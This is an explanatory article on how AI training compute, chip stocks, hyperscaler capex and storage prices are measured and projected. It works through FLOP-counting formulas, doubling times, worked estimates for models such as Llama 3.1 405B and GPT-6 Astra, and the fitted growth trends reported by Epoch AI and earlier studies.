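# Measuring and projecting the growth of AI training compute, data storage and investment since the 2000s

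## Units, growth rates and what they count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training a typical research model from 2010 took about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶, the highest estimate for any model so far. Over the same years, spending on AI rose from the scale of research budgets to hundreds of billions of dollars a year as companies bought chips and built data centres. Data storage, which training also needs, grew steadily cheaper until 2025 and 2026, when prices jumped.

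Many of the public figures on these trends come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Most of the figures are estimates, because developers and chip companies disclose only part of the information needed for an exact count.

### What training is

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the search for parameter values that make the formula's output useful. A language model is trained on text, which software first splits into tokens, units about the size of a short word (three English words make about four tokens on average). The parameters start at random values. The computer runs a stretch of text through the formula to predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and calculates what small change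 to each parameter would have reduced the error. It makes those changes and moves on to the next stretch. Developers usually then train the model further on tasks such as mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and the operations in this stage also count as training compute.

The number of operations gets so large because it depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Our World in Data, a publisher of research and statistics on global problems, puts the training text of GPT-2 (2019) at about 4 billion tokens and that of GPT-4 (2023) at almost 13 trillion, some 3,000 times as much. If a model uses all of its 100 billion parameters on each of 13 trillion tokens, there are 1.3 × 10²⁴ pairings of a parameter with a token, and each pairing takes several operations. Doubling both the parameters and the text requires about four times the compute.

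Developers pay for larger training runs because these have so far produced better models. More parameters let a model capture finer patterns, and more data makes it less likely to fit the quirks of a small sample. Since about 2020, researchers have found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute increase together, so a developer can train a few small models and forecast how well a much larger one will predict text. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of growth rates, describes the gains from scale as consistent. Its *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", though it also counts new algorithms and data as crucial. The link between scale and performance is an observed pattern that nobody has derived from first principles. It is also hard to isolate in the historical record, because the developers with the largest runs usually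 had newer methods and better data too.

### Operations, speeds and chips

One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 15,000 years to perform the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra, and a hundred thousand would need 54 days. In practice, training would take a good deal longer, because training runs achieve only a share of a chip's peak speed, called their utilization.

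The precision of each operation, measured in bits, matters as well as the number of operations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so some of the past growth in FLOP came from using less precise operations. The formats have little or no room to shrink further, so this source of growth is nearly exhausted.

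To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips ("dense" means the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A plain count of chips would miss this difference in speed. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

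The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's specifications on paper, but how much a chip gets done on a particular job also depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and its software. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents, systems that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while the chips' 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. (Inference is running a trained model to produce answers.) A growth figure for "AI compute" is therefore hard to interpret without its unit.

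### Stocks and flows

A stock is the amount that exists on a given date, and a flow is the amount added over a period. All the AI chips sold to date are a stock, which had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The chips sold in one quarter are a flow.

The stock of AI computing power and the flow of new sales can grow at different rates. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that quarterly sales, measured in computing power, have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The rate was roughly 6× in 2023, when the first wave of demand after ChatGPT coincided with the arrival of the H100. After such a slowdown, the stock grows somewhat faster than sales for a time, and the two rates then converge if sales keep growing at a steady rate. If sales stayed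 level from quarter to quarter, the stock would still rise until retirements of old chips matched new deliveries.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a flow, the amount a company spends in a given period on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google generally expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. One quarter's capex therefore pays for capacity that will run for years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of the more than $2 trillion they have spent in their entire history.

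Capex is only a loose measure of AI investment. Amazon's $78.7 billion for the quarter included $51.1 billion for its cloud division, AWS, and the rest went to other parts of the business. Epoch AI defines cash capex as purchases of property and equipment, but some companies also include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different totals for the same companies and quarter.

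### Growth factors and doubling times

The growth factor *g* of a quantity is its value at the end of a year divided by its value at the start. A quantity that grows at a constant rate reaches *g*² times its original value after two years and *g*³ times after three. The doubling time *T*, in months, is the time at which the accumulated growth equals 2, so that *g* raised to the power *T*/12 is 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

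*T* = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Three of the rates that recur in this field convert as follows:

- Training compute of frontier language models (here the five largest by training compute when released), 5× a year: 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 = 5.2 months.
- Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, 2.5× a year: 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 = 9.1 months, or about 9.
- Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjustment for inflation, 1.49× a year: 12 × 0.693 / 0.399 = 20.9 months, or 1.7 years.

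A doubling time of *T* months converts to an annual growth factor of *g* = 2 to the power 12/*T*. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is his observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is a growth factor of about 1.41 a year. Over six years, that rate gives an eightfold increase. Training compute growing 5× a year would increase more than 15,000-fold over the same period, so denser chips can explain only a small part of its growth.

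A growth factor can also be calculated from two data points. In Epoch AI's database, a language model from Johns Hopkins University took about 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train in September 2010, and GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ exactly sixteen years later. The ratio is 1.7 × 10¹⁰, and its sixteenth root gives a growth rate of 4.4× a year. Our World in Data gives almost the same rate, 4.3× a year since 2010, for the trend across notable models. These are models that meet Epoch AI's criteria of citations, benchmark results, historical importance or wide use. The agreement is partly luck, since another pair of models would have given a different rate. The trend is also based on incomplete data, because about half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

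Small differences in *g* compound into large ones. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the frontier trend runs from 4× to 6× a year. Over six years, that is growth of about 4,100-fold at the low end and about 46,700-fold at the high end, an elevenfold difference.

A constant rate can also describe any one year poorly. Epoch AI found that price-performance was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, growing 6% a year, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% figure is the average across both periods. The changes look smoother over a longer span. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, in constant dollars, and is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times the speed.

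Growth factors can be multiplied and divided. If training compute grows 5× a year and the amount of compute each dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, the cost of a frontier training run should grow by 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4× a year. Epoch AI's dashboard lists 3.5×. The figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough check.

### Compute and ability

Training compute is an input that covers one training run and excludes earlier experiments and later inference. It also doesn't measure how well the developer used the operations. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic efficiency. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and a developer's compute grows 5× a year. After one year, the developer could get results that would have taken 15 times its original compute with the old methods. Growth in compute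 can therefore be well below or above growth in ability, depending on how one scores ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Growth in training compute showed no comparable jump. Compute still accounts for part of the difference, because reasoning models use far more of it at inference, which training figures exclude.

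The price of a fixed level of performance shows the effect of better methods more directly, though mixed with several other effects. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, Roodman and Bye found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves 0.53⁴, or about 0.08, of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

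The rate at which a given level of performance gets cheaper varies with the task and over time. It was 7× to 10× a year on games and 16× to 19× a year on mathematics. The price of a newly reached level of performance fell at a rate of 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think this slowdown may reflect a premium that companies can charge until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study, found a slower decline of 5× to 10× a year.

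Chips improved by only 1.49× a year per dollar, so hardware accounts for a small part of a 13× fall. About 9× a year remains for everything else, including better algorithms, smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient serving software and thinner profit margins. One reader of the article objected that AI companies have sold at a loss with investors' money, and such subsidies could explain some of the fall if they grew as a share of cost during the period. A bigger limitation is that benchmark questions are a narrow sample of work. A business that uses AI also pays for retries, checking and human review, and those costs may not fall nearly as fast.

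### The latest rates

The table's capex trend covers five hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts their capex growth at 70% a year. Capex at the four companies in Fitzgerald's count, which omits Oracle, has recently grown faster. Storage has no single rate because its price changed direction.

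| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | 5.2 months | Trend in the top 5 models since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold per quarter, in computing power | 2.5× | 9 months | Estimated sales since 2024 | Juniewicz and You |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× (90% interval 1.36× to 1.66×) | 1.7 years | Chips sold from 2023 to 2025, in constant dollars | Epoch AI |
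| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months | Trend in estimated training costs | Epoch AI |
| Storage prices | Long decline, then a rise in 2025 and 2026 | None | Price per unit of capacity | |
| Capex of the hyperscalers | 1.7× since GPT-4's release; 1.84× in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (four companies) | 1.3 years; 1.1 years | Company filings and results | Epoch AI; Fitzgerald |

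## Estimating the compute of one training run

Few developers publish the training compute of their newest models, so outside analysts estimate it with two standard methods. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of data to calculate how many operations the training required. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run to calculate how many operations the chips performed.

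### Counting operations

A dense language model uses all its parameters on every token. For such a model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model's layers to find out what contributed to the error. At each layer, it calculates the effect of the parameters, so that it can adjust them, and the effect of the inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of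 text. If the model reads the same text more than once, each reading is included in the count.

The rule is only approximate. The original transformer of 2017, which introduced the design behind most of today's language models, had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training. For this small model, the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The rule's estimate is higher mainly because it includes 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers without any arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. These tables are a much smaller share of a large model, so they affect its estimate less. Long passages of text make the rule's estimate too low, because it ignores the operations that compare each token with the others in the passage.

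Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which part of the network is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the analyst should count only the active parameters, which are the ones used on each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion on each token, using all 400 billion in the formula overstates its training compute tenfold.

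### Counting chips and time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications and depends on the number format. For an H100, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and the 16-bit speed is about half that. As with H100-equivalents, analysts normally leave out the extra speed a chip can gain by skipping zeros.

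Utilization is usually the least certain input. It falls below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because few workloads divide evenly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30% to 50%, but cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Measurements are scarce, and only 22 of the models had a utilization estimate when Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its components.

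Analysts often have to fill in missing inputs. OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day), but not the number format or the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company would probably have used the faster format, and 30% utilization, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

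### Both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published all the inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches Meta's own figure. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, as much as 16,384 chips would use in 78 days. It trained with 16-bit numbers and achieved a utilization of 38% to 43%. With a utilization of 40%, the second method gives

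(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is 16% higher. Interruptions may explain part of the gap, since chip-hours can accumulate while a run is stopped for repairs. The chip-hours may also include later stages of training that the token count leaves out.

If Meta had not published its utilization, assuming the usual range of 30% to 50% would have given an estimate between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the 8-bit speed by mistake would have given 8.8 × 10²⁵, more than twice Meta's figure. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because that method does not require guessing utilization.

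### When the developer discloses little

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4. According to a widely reported leak, the run used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the leak is right, a utilization of 30% to 50% implies a total of between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Sometimes analysts can only estimate a training run's compute from the data centre's electricity supply. Epoch AI calculates the power that a training run draws as the number of chips, times the power per chip, times 1.82 for the rest of the server, times a factor for cooling and other losses in the building (1.08 in 2025). Analysts can reverse this formula to estimate the number of chips from the power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,380 watts including the server and building,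 so a 100-megawatt site could power about 73,000 H100s. At 40% utilization and with 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

Each unknown widens the range. Suppose the run took between 50 and 150 days, used between half and all of the site's chips, achieved 30% to 50% utilization and used either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The estimate could be anywhere from 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 20-fold range. The extremes are unlikely, since every input would have to shift the estimate in the same direction, but the example assumes that the analyst knows the type of chip and has identified the right building.

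Remarks about cost can also be used to estimate compute, because dividing a budget by the price of chip time gives chip-hours. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used them to estimate that training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI had even less information about Claude Opus 4, so it reasoned from Anthropic's smaller models and rival models of the same generation to reach an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

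The last resort is to infer compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to find the compute that would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. To check the curves, it leaves out some of the results and tests whether the estimates are still accurate. It also tries to limit the comparison to models with similarly efficient algorithms. Because these estimates already assume a link between compute and performance, researchers who study that link have to exclude them.

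### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Inferring compute from performance fails when a developer finds a better way to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed better than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute, although the exact numbers are uncertain. An analyst going by benchmark scores would have assigned it more.

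Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text, and post-training covers all later training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training techniques for reasoning models then made it possible to cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. For example, a model that had needed 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training could be matched with 10 and 1, reducing the total from 101 units to 11. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving as a rough figure because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

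OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computing capacity for experiments, and enough good post-training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023, so OpenAI had reason to release a new model soon. A smaller model was quicker to experiment on. It was also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. Epoch AI inferred this from public information, since OpenAI has not confirmed the compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

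Epoch AI expected the reduction in compute to be temporary. Post-training could be scaled up with little additional compute because it started from a small base, but once it became a large part of the total, scaling it further would raise total compute significantly. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, and the record estimate for GPT-6 Astra supports that prediction.

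### What belongs in the total

Estimating training compute from pre-training tokens alone becomes less reliable as developers shift toward post-training. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training 10× every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and an estimate based only on pre-training would then miss half the total.

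The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model generates many attempts at each problem, and each token it generates takes a forward pass, or about 2 operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes about 6 more. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many it was trained on. In an early example, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used most of its training compute to simulate games that produced data, according to Epoch AI.

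An analyst who assigns all of a company's research chip time to the model it released will overestimate the compute of the training run, because some of that time went to experiments. Including experiments can also change which of two models ranks higher. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are counted, though its final training run was smaller.

When a developer adapts an existing model, Epoch AI includes the original model's compute in the new model's total. This is reasonable for a single model, but adding up the totals of several models built on the same base counts the base model's compute several times. Epoch AI's documentation is less clear on whether the total includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. One page puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the description reproduced in Our World in Data's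 *Notable AI models* includes it in the total.

Which compute to count is less settled for models that learn from the output of other models. A developer can have a large model write training text for a small one, a form of distillation. The small model's own training run may use little compute, but the model could not have reached the same quality without the large model's earlier run. Epoch AI leaves open whether the large model's compute should count toward the small model's total.

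Differences in how researchers count operations can also double a compute estimate. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two, in line with chip specifications. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

### The database and its confidence labels

Epoch AI's database covered more than 3,700 models from the 1950s onwards when Our World in Data retrieved it on 26 November 2026. It began as the data for a study of compute trends. An automated search now looks for new models each week, staff add others by hand, and Epoch AI aims to include major models within two weeks of release. The database distinguishes three overlapping groups:

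- Notable models meet one of the criteria already listed, such as more than 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or cost over $1 million to develop.
- Frontier models were among the top 10 by training compute when released, so the bar rises over time.
- Large-scale models took more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed bar.

Each compute figure has a label for its source: the developer's own report, hardware, cost, benchmarks or a count of operations. A second label gives the figure's uncertainty as a 90% interval.

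| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× in either direction | The developer's figure, or details such as 30,000 H100s for 45 days |
| Likely | Within 10× | The same methods with weaker inputs, such as a detailed leak |
| Speculative | Within 31× | A best guess, for example from models of similar ability |

Epoch AI labels GPT-4 "Speculative" because the estimate relies on secondhand reports. Taken literally, the label implies an interval from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP around the compute estimate of 2 × 10²⁵, a nearly 1,000-fold range. This may overstate the uncertainty in compute, since the label applies to the most uncertain of three values: compute, parameter count and training data size.

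Missing entries are a more serious problem than wide intervals. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, so a ranking covers only the models that Epoch AI could estimate. The top seven all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data. Anthropic may be absent because its runs were smaller or because it discloses too little for an estimate.

### The largest runs and the EU threshold

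Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra overtook it that September with almost twice as much.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Bhatia |
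| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | Bhatia |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Bhatia |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Bhatia |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Our World in Data |

Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, puts the compute of GPT-6 Astra at more than 50 million times that of GPT-1. OpenAI used to increase compute about 100× with each whole-number generation. GPT-6 Astra took only about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas two such steps would have meant a 10,000-fold increase.

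Public statements about the hardware allow a rough check. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. Each has a 16-bit peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them would need 87 to 145 days at the usual utilization, or half as long with 8-bit numbers. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, so the hardware is consistent with the estimate, but it would also be consistent with one half or twice as large. The article at one point refers to 100,000 server racks instead of GPUs. A rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so using that figure would overstate the compute 72-fold.

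Errors in these estimates can have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers know how many chip-hours they used, but regulators and the public often have to rely on outside estimates to judge whether a developer should have declared a model.

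Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about four times the threshold by either method, and GPT-6 Astra's is 94 times the threshold. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is slightly above it. The Speculative interval for GPT-4 runs from well below the threshold to far above it. For a small model that learned from a large one, whether it exceeds the threshold may depend less on the estimate than on whether the large model's compute counts.

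## Fitting a growth rate to training compute

Four studies published between 2018 and 2024 drew on much the same public record, but their doubling times for training compute range from 3.4 months to more than two years. The results differ mostly because the researchers included different models and allowed the trend to change at different points. An error in any one compute estimate usually matters less than the choice of models, because a growth rate is fitted to many estimates.

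### How the fit works

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase. In log-linear regression, analysts plot the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and find the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and 10 raised to the slope is the annual growth factor.

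Five very large models serve as a small example. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) at 2.1 × 10²⁵, Gemini Ultra (December 2023) at 5.0 × 10²⁵, Grok 3 (February 2025) at 3.5 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4 (July 2025) at 5.0 × 10²⁶. The base-10 logarithms are 23.49, 25.32, 25.70, 26.54 and 26.70. The best-fit line through them rises by 0.634 a year, so compute grew by a factor of 10^0.634, or 4.3×, a year. All five models lie within about 12% of the line.

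The fit is so close because all five were the largest known models of their day. Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models since 2010 gives growth of 4.7× a year (the headline figure on the same page is 4.4×), with an R² of 0.60, so release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The rest is the spread among models of the same age, which can differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Two image models from the summer of 2017, PyramidNet and Google's JFT, were trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁵ and 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

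Researchers often use bootstrapping to find out how much a rate depends on which models are in the sample. They draw models at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some models then appear more than once and others not at all. They fit a line to the new sample, repeat the procedure about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 90% or 95% of the rates. In the example above, a draw with GPT-4 twice and GPT-3 missing gives a rate of 4.1× a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 in each round, to allow for errors in the estimates.

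Small samples give very wide intervals. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means compute was shrinking, so this sample does not establish whether compute was growing or shrinking. A narrow interval can also mislead, because bootstrapping only resamples the models already in the dataset and does not account for models whose developers published nothing.

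The date assigned to each model is another source of error. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that Epoch AI uses the release date because outsiders often don't know when training began. A constant delay between training and release would not affect the slope, but a change in the delay would. Sevilla thought that companies' unreleased models might be two to four times as large as the released ones, which is a lead of five to ten months if training compute grows 5× a year.

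### Which models count

Sevilla and colleagues point out that adding small, little-cited models evenly across all years would lower the fitted line without changing its slope. The slope changes when the mix of large and small models shifts over time, and the rules for choosing notable models make such a shift likely.

One of these rules, set out in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, admits models that cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. This rule selects models for their compute, the quantity under study. Few early models could have met it, so it adds mainly recent large models and probably makes the fitted line steeper. The citation threshold, which Epoch AI gives as 5,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, also excludes some small recent models, because citations take years to accumulate.

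The database's coverage is also uneven, with 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years as of June 2026. Epoch AI took the early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews, so the trend before 2010 describes the systems that historians of the field remember.

### Tenfold growth, then a standstill

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 AI systems to estimate how fast training compute was growing. The series began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto whose success helped make deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) the dominant method in AI. Compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 10× a year. It rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017.

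Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so their growth rate describes the largest training runs. They left important results that used little compute out of the fit and listed them separately. One of these was the original transformer of June 2017, at about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used around 20,000 times as much four months later. In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, close to Moore's law.

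By early 2021, the fast trend no longer matched new models. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled at about the time OpenAI published its article. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have used almost 600 times as much.

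Both results depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which was near the end of OpenAI's series and the starting point of Lyzhov's comparison. Its very high compute estimate makes growth look faster in OpenAI's series and slower in Lyzhov's comparison. That estimate is now in doubt, because Epoch AI's table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a few hundred times below the earlier estimates, possibly because the new figure leaves out the simulated games that generated its training data.

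The revision would turn the apparent slowdown after AlphaGo Zero into a speedup. The estimated growth rate from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would fall from 12× to 4.2× a year, and the rate from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 would rise from 1.2× to 11× a year. Google's translation system GNMT, released in September 2016, is a better dividing point because its old and new estimates agree, at nearly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Growth was 11× a year from AlexNet to GNMT and 2.9× a year from GNMT to GPT-3. Growth therefore still slowed when AlphaGo Zero is excluded, but it came nowhere near stopping.

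### Three periods

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, several times as many as the earlier studies, and divided them into three groups.

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
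| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

The first rate roughly follows Moore's law, and the second coincides with the rise of deep learning. Many accounts date that rise to AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large models on graphics processors by then. Starting in 2012 instead changes the doubling time by only about 0.1 months.

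The third group is more debatable, and Sevilla and colleagues were themselves not confident in the distinction. It begins with AlphaGo in late 2015 and contains models that took about 100 times as much compute as the existing trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues picked these models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. A model qualifies if its compute, on a logarithmic scale, is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 increases the group from 20 models to 32 and lengthens its doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. Treating these models as a separate group affects the result more, because a single fit to all models from 2016 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 6.7 months.

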